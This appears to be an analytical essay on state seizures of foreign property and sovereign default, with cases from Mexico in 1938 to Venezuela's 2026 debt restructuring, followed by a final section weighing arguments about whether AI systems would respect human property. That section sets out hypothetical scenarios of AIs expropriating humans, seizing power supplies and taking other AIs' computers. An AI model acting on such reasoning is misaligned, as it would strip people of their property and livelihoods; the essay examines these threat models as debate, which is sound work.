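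Seizures and defaults came in separate waves, which counts against Cole and Kehoe's theory that a default on bankers frightens away oil companies. Banks lent heavily to developing countries in the 1970s, the decade with the most seizures, so they can't have taken seizures as a strong warning. But there was also more direct investment to seize in the 1970s and more bank debt to default on in the 1980s, and that alone could explain the separate waves.

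Over the whole period, countries that defaulted also tended to seize foreign property. Nearly 70% of countries either did both at some point or did neither. If defaults and seizures were unrelated, a pattern this strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Investors could reasonably infer something about a country's institutions from its record, even if a single seizure is little help in predicting next year's bond payment.

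### Mexico, Iran, Chile and Saudi Arabia

The size of the penalty in the oil example depends on whether the state can produce the oil, whether it can sell it, and what other governments do. Four well-known cases differ on all three.

Mexico seized its foreign oil companies in March 1938, after they defied a court ruling on workers' pay. The companies organized a boycott, and Mexico sold oil to Germany and Italy instead. Mexican workers kept the fields running, though output had been falling since the early 1920s and the companies had not been investing much. The United States applied economic pressure but did not send troops, and Mexico agreed in 1942 to pay the remaining American companies about 24 million dollars. British owners settled in 1947 for about 81 million dollars plus interest.

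The companies had claimed far more, and historians long considered the settlement a bargain for Mexico. Noel Maurer disputed this in *The Empire Struck Back* (2011), arguing that the companies had manoeuvred a reluctant President Roosevelt into supporting them and that Mexico paid more than their property was worth. He also found that neither oil workers' wages nor the government's oil revenue rose after the seizure. If he is right, Mexico's leaders gained control of the industry and popularity at home but little money.

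Iran had a much harder time after it nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the forerunner of BP, in 1951. The British technicians left, and Britain threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil. A few large companies controlled most of the world's tankers and refused to carry Iran's oil, while producers in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq replaced the missing supply. Iran's oil output fell by more than 95% between 1950 and 1952.

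In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Under a 1954 deal, Iran formally kept ownership of the oil, but a group of foreign companies ran the industry and gave Iran half the profits. The company that had held the monopoly got only 40% of the group, because American companies insisted on a share. Skills and shipping both mattered in Iran, and the boycott had cut off most of its oil revenue well before the coup.

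Chile took over its large American-owned copper mines in 1971, after a unanimous vote in its Congress. By then Chileans did most of the skilled work at the mines. President Salvador Allende's government calculated that two of the companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, had made so much excess profit that it owed them nothing for their main mines. Kennecott went to court in Europe to claim the proceeds of Chilean copper, and the United States worked to restrict loans to Chile. The military government that overthrew Allende in 1973 agreed to compensate the companies but kept the mines.

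Chile's seizure of its copper mines doesn't fit the price theory, since copper prices had fallen sharply from the year before. Thomas and Worrall list Chile among the countries that seized property mainly for political reasons after a change of regime. The generals who replaced Allende needed foreign loans and had no wish to defend his calculation of compensation. But returning the mines would have meant giving up a large source of revenue, and Chileans could clearly run the mines themselves.

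Saudi Arabia got control of its oil with far less trouble. It bought 25% of the four American companies' interest in Aramco in 1973, raised its share to 60% in 1974, and completed the purchase by 1980. It paid the owners, who went on supplying managers and buying the oil. Aramco had trained Saudi staff for decades, but no Saudi became its president until the 1980s. The gradual purchase gave the companies a reason to keep helping, because they still had profits and oil supplies to lose. Oil prices were also very high, so the government could afford the purchase and could wait to complete it.

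A state that compensates the company profits less from a takeover but also faces less retaliation. If the company is satisfied, it has no reason to start a boycott, and its home government has no reason to impose sanctions.

Sanctions can also backfire. In 1962 the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to countries that seized American property and didn't take steps towards compensation within six months. Thomas and Worrall describe the only time a president invoked it, in 1963, after Sri Lanka nationalized the oil distribution facilities of three American companies. Having lost its aid, Sri Lanka had nothing more to lose, and it nationalized almost all the rest.

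### Investment treaties and arbitration

Foreign investors used to depend on their governments to take up such disputes. Since the 1960s they have increasingly been able to bring claims themselves, under treaties in which states promise not to take foreign investors' property without compensation. More than 2,500 of these treaties are now in force. Many allow a company to take its claim to the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), where three arbitrators usually hear it. All ICSID member states have agreed to treat an award of money as if their own highest court had ordered it, although sovereign immunity still protects most state property from seizure.

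Even a modest award can deter a seizure. In the oil example, the state gains 400 dollars a year at a price of 100 dollars, and the company loses 4,000. If the state expected to pay the company 10% of its loss, it would gain nothing. If it expected to pay 40%, it would not gain at any price, because so much of the company's loss is waste that doesn't benefit the state.

But a government that seizes a field may not expect to pay for years. An ICSID case usually takes five to ten years, according to Perfil's *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise* (2026). If the government discounts future payments at 15% a year, an award paid in eight years with 5% interest costs it about half as much as paying now. The politicians who seize the property may also leave their successors to pay.

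Nobody can say reliably what share of awards states pay, because there is no complete public record and many winners settle privately for less. Most states seem to pay or settle in the end, but a few, including Venezuela, have left large awards unpaid. In 2013 Argentina settled five old awards with government bonds at a discount of about a quarter, a year after the United States had withdrawn some of its trade preferences over unpaid awards. Argentina still hasn't paid a 2017 award over the nationalized airline Aerolíneas Argentinas. Perfil puts the amount due at $390 million and reports that American courts have allowed a fund to seek Argentine assets to collect it.

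Treaties may also protect investors who got their contracts by bribery. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, a study of seizures between 1990 and 2014, found that stronger protection for investors was associated with more seizures, but only where people regarded the government as very corrupt. It attributes these seizures to illicit deals. A company that expects a treaty to protect it may be more willing to make a corrupt deal, which a later government has reason to undo.

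### Argentina and the shareholders of YPF

Argentina seized 51% of the oil company YPF from the Spanish company Repsol in 2012, and in 2014 agreed to compensate Repsol with about $5 billion in bonds. The longer dispute is with minority shareholders. YPF's bylaws required anyone who took control to offer to buy out the other shareholders, and Argentina made no such offer.

The largest of these shareholders, Petersen, had borrowed to buy its shares and planned to repay the loans from YPF's dividends. After the takeover the dividends stopped and Petersen went bankrupt. It sold most of its claim to Burford Capital, a firm that finances lawsuits for a share of the proceeds, as Letters Blogatory's *Case of the day* (2026) explains. In 2023 Judge Loretta Preska in New York ordered Argentina to pay 16.1 billion dollars to Petersen and another shareholder, the investment fund Eton Park. The award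 was more than three times what Repsol had accepted for a much larger stake.

An appeals court reversed the judgment by two votes to one on 27 March 2026. According to Mint's *Big win for Argentina*, Judge Denny Chin wrote that Argentina had committed a "knowing and flagrant violation of the promises it made to foreign investors", but that Argentine law didn't allow the shareholders' claim. The majority held that the country's expropriation law ruled out their case and that the bylaws weren't a contract that entitled them to these damages. The full appeals court refused to rehear the case in June, and Preska formally cancelled her judgment in October, according to MercoPress's *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026).

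Burford has asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, and Argentina filed its opposition on 2 December 2026. Fifteen American states support Burford's request. The US Justice Department has backed Argentina five times during the litigation, according to Argentine officials cited in La Nación's *Juicio por YPF*. The department had opposed an order to hand over Argentina's YPF shares because foreign courts might make similar orders against American property. An analyst quoted in Infobae's *A 8 meses de que Argentina ganara el juicio por YPF* (2026) expects the Supreme Court to ask for the US government's opinion and decide in 2027 whether to hear the case.

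In September Burford also brought an ICSID claim for $14.4 billion. That case has barely begun. The New York ruling may not settle the dispute, because a treaty tribunal doesn't have to accept a state's own law as a complete defense.

### Niger's unsold uranium

Niger's military government nationalized the uranium company Somaïr in June 2025. The French state-controlled company Orano had owned 63.4% of it, under an arrangement dating from a 1968 concession. According to the government's own figures, Orano received 86% of the revenue from the country's uranium between 1971 and 2024, and Niger only 9.2%. This claim helps explain why the seizure was popular.

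Niger has found it much harder to sell the uranium than to take the mine. In September 2025 an ICSID tribunal ordered it not to sell or transfer the stock that Somaïr had produced. A convoy reportedly left the mine that November, and Orano called this a breach of the order. allAfrica's *Niger* (2026) reports that French prosecutors then opened a criminal investigation into organized theft. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Uranium du Niger* (2026), Niger had still exported none of the stock, worth about 380 million dollars, by May 2026.

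The tribunal cannot seize uranium in the desert, but it has made buyers afraid of being sued. Niger is also landlocked and on bad terms with some of the neighbours whose ports it needs. This resembles the boycott of Iranian oil, except that a legal order now helps keep buyers away, as an agreement among the oil companies once did.

In February 2026 Niger's leader, Abdourahamane Tiani, offered to return Orano's share of the uranium mined before the seizure, but said that everything mined since belonged to Niger (Miningmx, *Niger to return French uranium stockpile*). No settlement followed, and the government cancelled Orano's concession at Arlit in May. In August it gave a permit Orano had held there to a new state company (World Nuclear News, *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company*, 2026).

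### Pressure through taxes and permits

A government can get much of what it wants without declaring a seizure. In December 2006 Shell sold control of the Sakhalin-2 oil and gas project to Russia's state gas company after an environmental agency threatened to withdraw the project's licence. Kazakhstan cited environmental violations when it suspended work on the Kashagan oil field in 2007. Some such complaints are justified, so it is hard for an arbitrator to tell ordinary regulation from a disguised seizure. The foreign company can also stay on as operator, so the state loses less output than it would by running the field alone.

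Mali used such methods against the Canadian company Barrick, which owned 80% of the Loulo-Gounkoto gold mines. A new mining code in 2023 raised the state's share of mining profits, and the government demanded unpaid taxes. It detained four Barrick employees in November 2024 and blocked the company's gold exports. Barrick started an ICSID case in December. The government took about three tonnes of gold from the site by helicopter in January 2025, and Barrick stopped mining. In June a Malian court put the mines under a temporary administrator.

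Mali and Barrick settled in November 2025. Mali agreed to release the employees, drop the charges and return control of the mines, and Barrick agreed to withdraw its arbitration claim. Barrick also reportedly agreed to pay about 430 million dollars and accept the new mining code. With gold near record prices, both sides were losing a great deal while the mines stood idle or ran far below capacity. The settlement gave Mali a larger share of the profits and an experienced operator, and let Barrick keep mines that it could not have moved elsewhere.

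## Venezuela from the 2007 oil seizures to the 2026 restructuring

Mali agreed to return Barrick's mines about a year after it blocked their gold exports. Venezuela seized three oil projects from the American company ConocoPhillips in 2007, and at the end of 2026 the company was still trying to collect most of its compensation. Over those years, Venezuela faced arbitration, lawsuits, the loss of foreign credit, sanctions and finally an American military operation.

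### The takeovers of 1976 and 2007

Venezuela first nationalized its oil in January 1976, when a new state company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), took over the industry. About 20 foreign companies received roughly $1 billion in all, according to FactCheck.org's *Explaining Trump’s Claim That Venezuela ‘Stole’ U.S. Oil*. Their lost assets were worth about $5 billion, according to an estimate in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says Venezuela stole U.S. oil, land and assets. Here’s the history* (2026). The companies didn't fight hard for the difference because their concessions would have expired in 1983 anyway, they had no treaty tribunal to turn to, and some of them won new contracts to market the oil and supply technology.

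In the 1990s the government invited foreign companies back to develop the very heavy oil of the Orinoco Belt. ConocoPhillips and others spent billions of dollars on wells and processing plants. Oil prices then rose, and President Hugo Chávez's government raised royalties and taxes. In 2007 it required the companies to give PDVSA at least 60% of each Orinoco project. This closely followed Vernon's obsolescing bargain, since the companies couldn't take the plants away.

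Chevron and at least three other large companies accepted the new contracts. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips couldn't agree on terms with the government, which took everything they had in the projects.

Suppose a company's stake is worth $5 billion and the new contract would leave it with $3 billion. If it refuses, it can claim the full $5 billion in arbitration, but leaving is the better choice only if it expects to collect more than 60% of its claim, after allowing for the wait. By that standard Chevron was right to stay, since it went on making money in Venezuela while ConocoPhillips has collected far less than 60%. But a company with oil fields in many countries may also refuse a bad deal to discourage other governments from demanding the same.

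### What the arbitrators awarded

ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips each brought claims against the state at ICSID and against PDVSA at the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a private arbitration body.

| Company | Tribunal | Year | Award | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | ICC | 2012 | $908 million | Paid |
| ExxonMobil | ICSID | 2014 | $1.6 billion | About $1.4 billion annulled in 2017 |
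| ExxonMobil | ICSID | 2023 | $985 million | Amount still due is disputed |
| ConocoPhillips | ICC | 2018 | $2 billion | $794 million paid by the end of 2025 |
| ConocoPhillips | ICSID | 2019 | $8.7 billion, later $8.5 billion | Upheld in 2025, nothing paid |

ExxonMobil had asked ICSID for $14.7 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Mobil and others v. Venezuela*, so it won only a small part of its claim even before the annulment. How much Venezuela still owes ExxonMobil is unclear. Bloomberg's *Exxon Awarded $77 Million in $1.4 Billion Venezuela Claim* (2023) reported that the last tribunal treated most of the new award as already paid through the ICC case, which left $77 million. ExxonMobil told an American court that the whole $985 million was unpaid. The court gave judgment for that amount, but Venezuela hadn't come to court to contest it.

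After ConocoPhillips won its ICC award in April 2018, it went to courts in the Dutch Caribbean to seize PDVSA's oil and the island terminals from which PDVSA shipped much of its exports. By August PDVSA had agreed to pay about $500 million within 90 days and the rest over four and a half years, and ConocoPhillips suspended the seizures, according to a company statement reproduced by Shale Experts. This is close to the bargain Bulow and Rogoff described, in which a debtor pays its creditors to leave its trade alone.

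PDVSA later defaulted on the settlement, according to a letter from ConocoPhillips (2026) to members of Congress. It may have been less willing to pay once its terminals were safe, but the US sanctions imposed on PDVSA in January 2019 also cut its income and made payments harder to send.

The $794 million that ConocoPhillips reports in its *Note 9—Contingencies and Commitments* is about 7.5% of the $10.5 billion the two tribunals awarded before interest. With interest, the company now claims about $12 billion.

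### How creditors reached Citgo

Venezuela's most valuable property abroad is Citgo, an oil refiner based in Houston. The state oil company, PDVSA, owns it through an American company, PDV Holding. American courts normally treat a state company as separate from the state, so creditors of the Venezuelan government had no obvious right to Citgo.

Venezuela expropriated a gold mine belonging to Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, in 2011, and arbitrators awarded the company $1.2 billion. Crystallex persuaded a federal court in Delaware that PDVSA was the government's "alter ego", meaning that the government controlled it so closely that the two were really one debtor. PDVSA lost its separate legal protection because the government had habitually used it for its own political and financial needs. The court could then let Crystallex pursue PDVSA's shares in PDV Holding, which were commercial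 property in the United States.

Other creditors followed, and the court began an auction in 2022. In November 2025 Judge Leonard Stark approved the sale of PDV Holding for $5.9 billion to Amber Energy, an affiliate of Elliott, the hedge fund whose subsidiary NML had sued Argentina. More than a dozen creditors claim a total of about $19 billion, so the price would cover about 31 cents of each dollar claimed. Delcy Rodríguez, then Venezuela's vice president, called the sale fraudulent, according to TRT World's *Venezuela denounces US-authorised 'forced sale' of Citgo parent company*.

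The creditors had won in court, but the sale still hadn't closed in early December 2026 because it needs a licence from the US Treasury. One person familiar with the talks said in February that the State Department was a main obstacle, while the Treasury and two other departments supported the sale (BIC Magazine's *Citgo struggles with long-term direction as sale process remains frozen*).

Holders of PDVSA bonds due in 2020 also have a claim on Citgo, because PDVSA pledged 50.1% of Citgo's shares to them in 2016. The Treasury has repeatedly stopped these bondholders from enforcing the pledge, most recently until 18 December 2026 (Farnetano, *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*, 2026). These orders don't block the auction (Sumarium, *Los detalles del alcance de la nueva «protección» a Citgo*, 2026).

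Venezuela and others have also appealed against the sale, claiming that the process appeared biased. The appeals judges seemed sceptical of that claim at a hearing in October, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*. News came on 1 December that Gold Reserve, a mining company with its own claim, had asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding. It cited Citgo's recovery and a bid of $12.13 billion, according to *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (Mann, 2026). That bid would cover about 64 cents of each dollar claimed, but a new auction would add delay.

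### The default of 2017 and American sanctions

Venezuela kept paying its bondholders for about three years after oil prices crashed in 2014, although this required severe cuts to imports of food and medicine. It had a lot to lose from a default, because PDVSA sold its oil abroad and owned refineries there that creditors could try to seize.

In August 2017 the US government barred Americans from buying new Venezuelan government debt that ran for more than 30 days, or new PDVSA debt that ran for more than 90. Venezuela defaulted late that year. Its economy ministry blames the sanctions for shutting the country out of capital markets and making payments hard to process even when it had the money, according to Orinoco Tribune's *Venezuela Says US Sanctions Largely Contributed to Its $237B Debt Burden*.

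The ministry's argument is only partly convincing. Oil output was already falling before the sanctions of August 2017, and investors wanted such high interest that Venezuela could hardly have afforded to refinance its debt. But the sanctions did block a restructuring, because they barred American funds from accepting new long-term bonds. They therefore probably did more to prolong the default than to cause it.

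Venezuela kept paying China, partly in oil, according to Misión Verdad's *Economic and Political Realism* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the government. China was also the main buyer of Venezuela's oil, so Venezuela had more to gain from paying China than from paying bondholders in New York.

The sanctions were a poor tool for collecting debts. The US government wanted political change in Venezuela, so President Nicolás Maduro couldn't have ended the sanctions by paying ConocoPhillips, and they left him less money to pay with. The years after 2017 are also a poor test of whether losing credit makes a government pay, because the sanctions would have kept Venezuela largely cut off from credit even if it had paid every bondholder.

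### The capture of Maduro

In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced a blockade of sanctioned oil tankers and wrote that it would continue until Venezuela returned the oil, land and other assets he accused it of stealing from the United States. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Delcy Rodríguez became acting president, and the US government took control of Venezuela's oil sales.

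Francisco Rodríguez, a Venezuelan economist at the University of Denver, told the Inquirer that the theft claim was baseless because the oil underground had always belonged to Venezuela and the companies had accepted compensation for the 1976 nationalization. ConocoPhillips has a much stronger complaint about the 2007 seizure, which a tribunal found unlawful, but the property belonged to the company, not the United States. Rodríguez also objected that the US government had used sanctions to stop Venezuela from paying and then accused it of theft. That argument applies to the unpaid awards of 2018 and 2019, but not to the decade before, when Venezuela could have compensated ConocoPhillips and didn't.

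As with the blockade of 1902, it is hard to say how much unpaid claims motivated the operation. American officials also spoke of drugs, security and future oil production. Once they controlled the oil money, they didn't put the old claims first. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the money would initially help stabilize Venezuela's economy and called repaying the companies a "longer term issue".

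In August the US and Venezuelan governments announced an agreement covering 17 oilfields with about 65 billion barrels. North American Blue Energy Partners would fund their development, and the US government would take 35% of that company's parent (Filimianova, 2026, *Venezuela Admits Its $237.5 Billion Debt Is Unsustainable*). The US government thus arranged to share in future oil profits while most of the companies' old claims were still unpaid.

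Bondholders made immediate paper gains. Some Venezuelan bonds that had traded at 6.25 cents on the dollar in 2020 rose to around 40 after Maduro's removal, according to the Atlantic Council's *Inside the power struggle over Venezuela’s debt restructuring*. Part of that rise may have come before the operation, and investors were also betting on an end to sanctions and a larger oil industry, so we can't tell from the price how much military force alone was worth to them.

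### The restructuring

Within a week of the capture, a committee of investment funds said it was ready to negotiate, but its members needed American permission. On 5 May the Treasury allowed Venezuela to hire advisers, but not to settle with creditors or pay them. On 13 May the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela (2026) announced a single restructuring of the debts of the state and PDVSA, and promised to publish its figures in June. Earthquakes on 24 June killed more than 6,000 people, and the full figures did not appear until 24 November.

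Estimates of the debt had varied widely. El País' *Los acreedores de Venezuela se alistan para renegociar sus bonos basura* (2026) suggested in January that it might reach $170 billion, and Shen (2026), in *Green Light, Red Tape*, gave a range of $150 billion to $200 billion. By June bne IntelliNews' *Venezuela set to disclose $240bn debt burden in largest sovereign restructuring* was reporting about $240 billion. The ministry's total of $237.5 billion, or 242% of GDP, explains much of the difference:

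| Type of debt at the end of 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Bonds and commercial loans | 116.5 |
| PDVSA's debts to suppliers, partners, pensioners and others | 67.3 |
| Arbitration claims | 26.3 |
| Loans from other governments and their banks | 23.3 |
| Loans from development banks such as the Inter-American Development Bank | 4.2 |

Venezuelan state bodies owe $57.6 billion of this to one another. Without it, the total is $179.9 billion, well within Shen's range.

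The bonds account for about $110 billion, including $46 billion of unpaid interest, or about 72 cents for each dollar of principal. A bond priced at 40 cents per dollar of principal therefore trades at about 23 cents per dollar owed.

By October the main creditor group had grown to hold $22 billion, or about 40% of the outstanding debt, according to Bloomberg's *El bloque de acreedores de Venezuela asciende a $22.000 millones* (2026). The 40% must refer to bond principal, since $22 billion is less than a tenth of everything Venezuela owes. A group that size may be able to block a deal on many of the bonds, but it can't agree to one on behalf of the oil companies or China, which is owed roughly $20 billion.

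ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, called Venezuela "uninvestable" in January. In November the company signed a non-binding memorandum with PDVSA to look at possible projects, but it still wants clear rules and strong legal protection before it invests. ConocoPhillips's chief executive signalled in February that recovering the company's money came before drilling new wells, as Bloomberg's *ConocoPhillips Wants Venezuelan Payback Before Drilling for Oil* (2026) reported. A company whose engineers the government needs may be able to recover an old claim as part of a new contract, which a bondholder can't do.

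Delcy Rodríguez told parliament on 1 December that she wanted a "friendly" agreement with creditors and that Venezuela didn't need to sell off its assets. She argued that starting the restructuring would give the country access to between $10 billion and $17 billion in loans from international institutions and other governments (Infobae's *Venezuela busca un acuerdo con sus acreedores para reestructurar su deuda externa* (2026)). Her argument is the clearest sign in this case that a government wants to settle in order to borrow. But she made it after the United States had removed Venezuela's president, eased sanctions and taken control of oil sales. These events happened within months of each other, so nobody can tell whether the prospect of new loans would have led Venezuela to seek a settlement if the United States hadn't used force.

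Venezuela's wish to borrow had not yet led it to pay either. In early December creditors had received no offer, and the oil companies' claims were still mostly unpaid. Rodríguez had hired auditors to examine the debt and refused to accept commercial debts caused by corruption. An adviser to the opposition leader María Corina Machado said that an unelected government had no right to restructure the debt, and promised a financial and legal audit if Machado came to power. Creditors who accept new bonds from Rodríguez will therefore have to consider whether an elected successor would honour them.

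## Would AI systems respect human property? Arguments and replies

Venezuela's creditors could go to foreign courts, and some had the backing of a powerful government. People living off income from their property in an economy run by AI systems might have neither. Suppose AI systems did nearly all the work, including that of police and judges, and made most of the decisions. Humans would earn almost nothing from labour and would live on dividends, interest and rent. They would be outside claimants, owed income by an economy they had little part in running.

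No AI-run economy exists, and AI systems legally own nothing today. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. The system can't make an enforceable contract, and its owner can delete it or take whatever it earns. Several people who think AIs could come to respect human property want to change the law so that AIs would have property of their own to lose.

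### Humans as retirees

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compared humans living among vastly more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. A retiree cares less than a worker about whether employers there value her skills, but she still wants cheap goods and protection from theft. She doesn't need to share her neighbours' values if they obey the law. Hanson argued that humans should judge such robots in the same way. If the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, human savings could buy "a comfortable if not central place" in their world.

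The robots would need that law for their dealings with each other, so they couldn't simply abolish it. But Hanson gave little reason to think they would keep applying it to humans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay about his claim, tries to give one. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim in smaller conflicts, and gives two reasons the group might hold together even if its members felt no compassion. First, anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority, and each person he approaches may report him. Second, once a majority has robbed one minority, its members belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbery, so many of them should expect to be in the next minority.

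### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* centres on this fear. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which is worth roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could pass a constitutional amendment stripping Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main deterrent is that everyone else would fear that their own property could be taken next. People would work and invest less, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy with it.

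His historical example is war communism, the policy of the same Bolshevik government that cancelled Russia's foreign debts. Between 1918 and 1921, the government took over industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and abolished private trade. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%.

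The civil war caused some of that collapse. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from the people who grew the grain and ran the factories. War communism is good evidence that producers need secure property, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a government took property only from people who produced nothing.

Assadi claims that his argument holds even when human labour is worthless, because human property would be safe as long as AIs worried about their own. He applies it to the paperclip maximizer, a standard example of an AI with an alien goal, which wants only to fill the world with paperclips. Such an AI could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It might prefer to own everything, but it could lose its savings if a revolt failed.

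The argument only works if AIs own something, and it isn't obvious why a company would pay to train an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi suggests that the company could train the AI to hand them over voluntarily, or that the law could give the company a share of the AI's earnings. Filan replied that a company able to train an AI to give away its wages could presumably train it to do whatever else people wanted, in which case property rights would add little to human safety. Assadi expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to train this way, but he thinks the values of later generations will drift, and he wants the property system in place before then.

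### Trade with humans who have something to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs could gain more from trading with humans than from robbing them. In their model, a side that attacks while the other is peaceful gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A single trade earns each side only 3, but the two sides can keep trading indefinitely, and after 1,667 trades each has earned more than 5,000.

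Humans and AIs could not trust each other's promises never to attack, since no court would survive an attack to enforce them. But courts can enforce a contract to supply a vaccine formula in return for computing time, which is why Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Even then, peace depends on what each side expects, because either side does better to attack if it thinks the other is about to. Salib and Goldstein think granting these rights would help show that humans intend to cooperate.

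Their calculation leaves out impatience. If an AI discounts the future too heavily, no number of exchanges is enough, though they say that discounting would only mean that more exchanges are needed. An endless series of exchanges worth 3 each is worth 5,000 today only if each one counts for at least 99.94% as much as the one before. An AI that traded with humans every day could meet this condition even if it valued a gain a year away at only about 80% of an immediate one. If it traded once a year, it would have to value that gain at 99.94% or more.

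The argument also works only if humans have something to sell. They could sell land and other resources, but only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. After that, humans would have to sell their work. Salib and Goldstein think AIs might pay for it even if the AIs were better at every task, because of what economists call comparative advantage. A lawyer who charges 1,000 dollars an hour might be able to do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose 500 dollars in fees. She is better off paying an accountant 300 dollars, even if he takes an hour.

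An AI that was short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its machines, because using chips to control repair robots would leave fewer for more valuable work. If it was short of energy instead, it would lose this reason to pay humans, because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would gain by seizing the world's power supply and letting humans starve.

They argue that human work could stay valuable for a long time, perhaps indefinitely. But they say their argument fails once human work has no value, and people who live entirely on shares and rent may already have reached that point. Assadi told Filan that this was the main difference between their proposal and his own.

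### Taxpayers and the old

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, also wants to give AIs a stake in existing law. He expects AIs to outcompete humans completely, and concludes that humanity's whole stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. He thinks it would be naive to rely on making every future AI love humans enough to give up its earnings. If Peru wanted a deal with China, he points out, it would look for terms that rewarded China for keeping the deal and penalized China for breaking it, rather than try to make Xi Jinping and all his successors fall in love with Peru.

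He compares AIs supporting humans to workers supporting pensioners. By his estimate, Americans earning six figures pay roughly 20% of their income to support the old. Few would voluntarily give that much to a 70-year-old stranger, but paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. They might leave if the rate were 99%, so he thinks humans should keep their demands on AIs moderate too. He also expects AIs that stay within the law to outgrow any that abandon it, because humans will start out owning the factories, power contracts and computers.

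That advantage would shrink as AIs built or bought factories of their own. Pensioners also have protection that human owners might lack, because they can vote and most taxpayers have parents and expect to grow old. A reader who replied to Patel's post doubted that humans could keep political power after losing economic power, and cited the European aristocracy, which lost both. The reader added that governments have needed human workers as a base of power but would no longer need them.

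### Property only for those who work

Filan's main objection to Assadi is that AIs could distinguish between those who do useful work and those who do none. They could seize the property of humans, who produce nothing, and leave the property of working AIs alone. A working AI would then have no reason to think its own property would be seized next.

Assadi answered that AIs won't all stay useful. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, and the weakest does simple jobs. Once newer models do those jobs better, the weakest AIs will live on their savings, as humans do. If the other AIs have by then set a precedent of robbing those who are no longer useful, the weakest AIs could be robbed too. They can foresee this, so they should oppose the seizure of human property while they still have some influence.

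This works only if AIs keep improving after humans have become obsolete. Filan thought they probably would for a long time, but that progress might eventually run out. Assadi suggested that even then, changes in fashion or in the way companies work could make one kind of AI less useful than another. He also raised the possibility that developers might upgrade old AIs to keep them employed, and asked why humans couldn't then be upgraded too. Filan thought that would be harder, because engineers can design an AI with future upgrades in mind.

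An AI that doesn't fear obsolescence might still have to worry about AIs that do. Filan imagined that the best AIs made up 60% of the workforce and weaker ones the other 40%. Assadi argued that if the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages, which could cost more than the seizure gained. Filan replied that the best AIs could also take the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi thought that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first, and that an efficient economy would always need small, cheap AIs for simple jobs.

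The reply about obsolescence is the best part of Assadi's case, because it gives a selfish AI a reason to protect people who are of no use to it. But an AI that expects to become obsolete could protect its wealth in other ways. It might leave its wealth to a newer model with the same goals, so that it would never be an idle owner. AIs could also agree to protect anyone who had once earned property by working for other AIs, which would cover every retired AI but leave out most humans.

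### Hens, pigs and ice cream sellers

AIs could also respect each other's property but not humans'. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argue this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he might rob you. Likewise, they argue, one AI could watch another take human property without expecting to lose its own. They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property, and all the big decisions, to mice. We can be fairly sure that the mice wouldn't stay in charge, even though we can't say when or how the humans would take over.

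Assadi replies to such comparisons that people don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. He borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Ants could do useful work such as cleaning the insides of pipes, and people would presumably pay them if ants could understand wages. Humans can already make agreements with AIs. Humans may not understand the most advanced arrangements that AIs make with each other, but Assadi thinks they don't need to. Amazon doesn't seize the stall of a man selling ice cream on the beach, for example, even though he doesn't understand the company's corporate structure or software.

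The ice cream seller is a poor guide, however, because police and courts protect him from Amazon, and Amazon would gain almost nothing by taking his stall. Humans, by contrast, might own a large part of the economy, and the police and judges would be AIs.

Filan pressed the comparison with animals, arguing that people kill pigs despite knowing that pigs don't want to die, and that fear of future AIs treating humans the same way doesn't stop them. Assadi agreed that it doesn't, but replied that animals don't observe a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about AIs more powerful than themselves. He argued that AIs, by contrast, will know from the start that better AIs are coming.

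Nobody ever recorded Yudkowsky and Soares's hen as the owner of her eggs, but humans and AIs could hold identical shares in the same company, on the same register. To take only the humans' shares, AIs would have to change rules that also protect their own, which might worry some of them.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* accepts that an obvious division between humans and AIs would weaken both of its reasons for expecting law to hold. Each AI could guess, without asking, that the others would join in seizing human property, and the seizure would look like a special case that threatened nobody else. The essay therefore recommends a world with many kinds of robots and robot-human combinations, all under the same laws.

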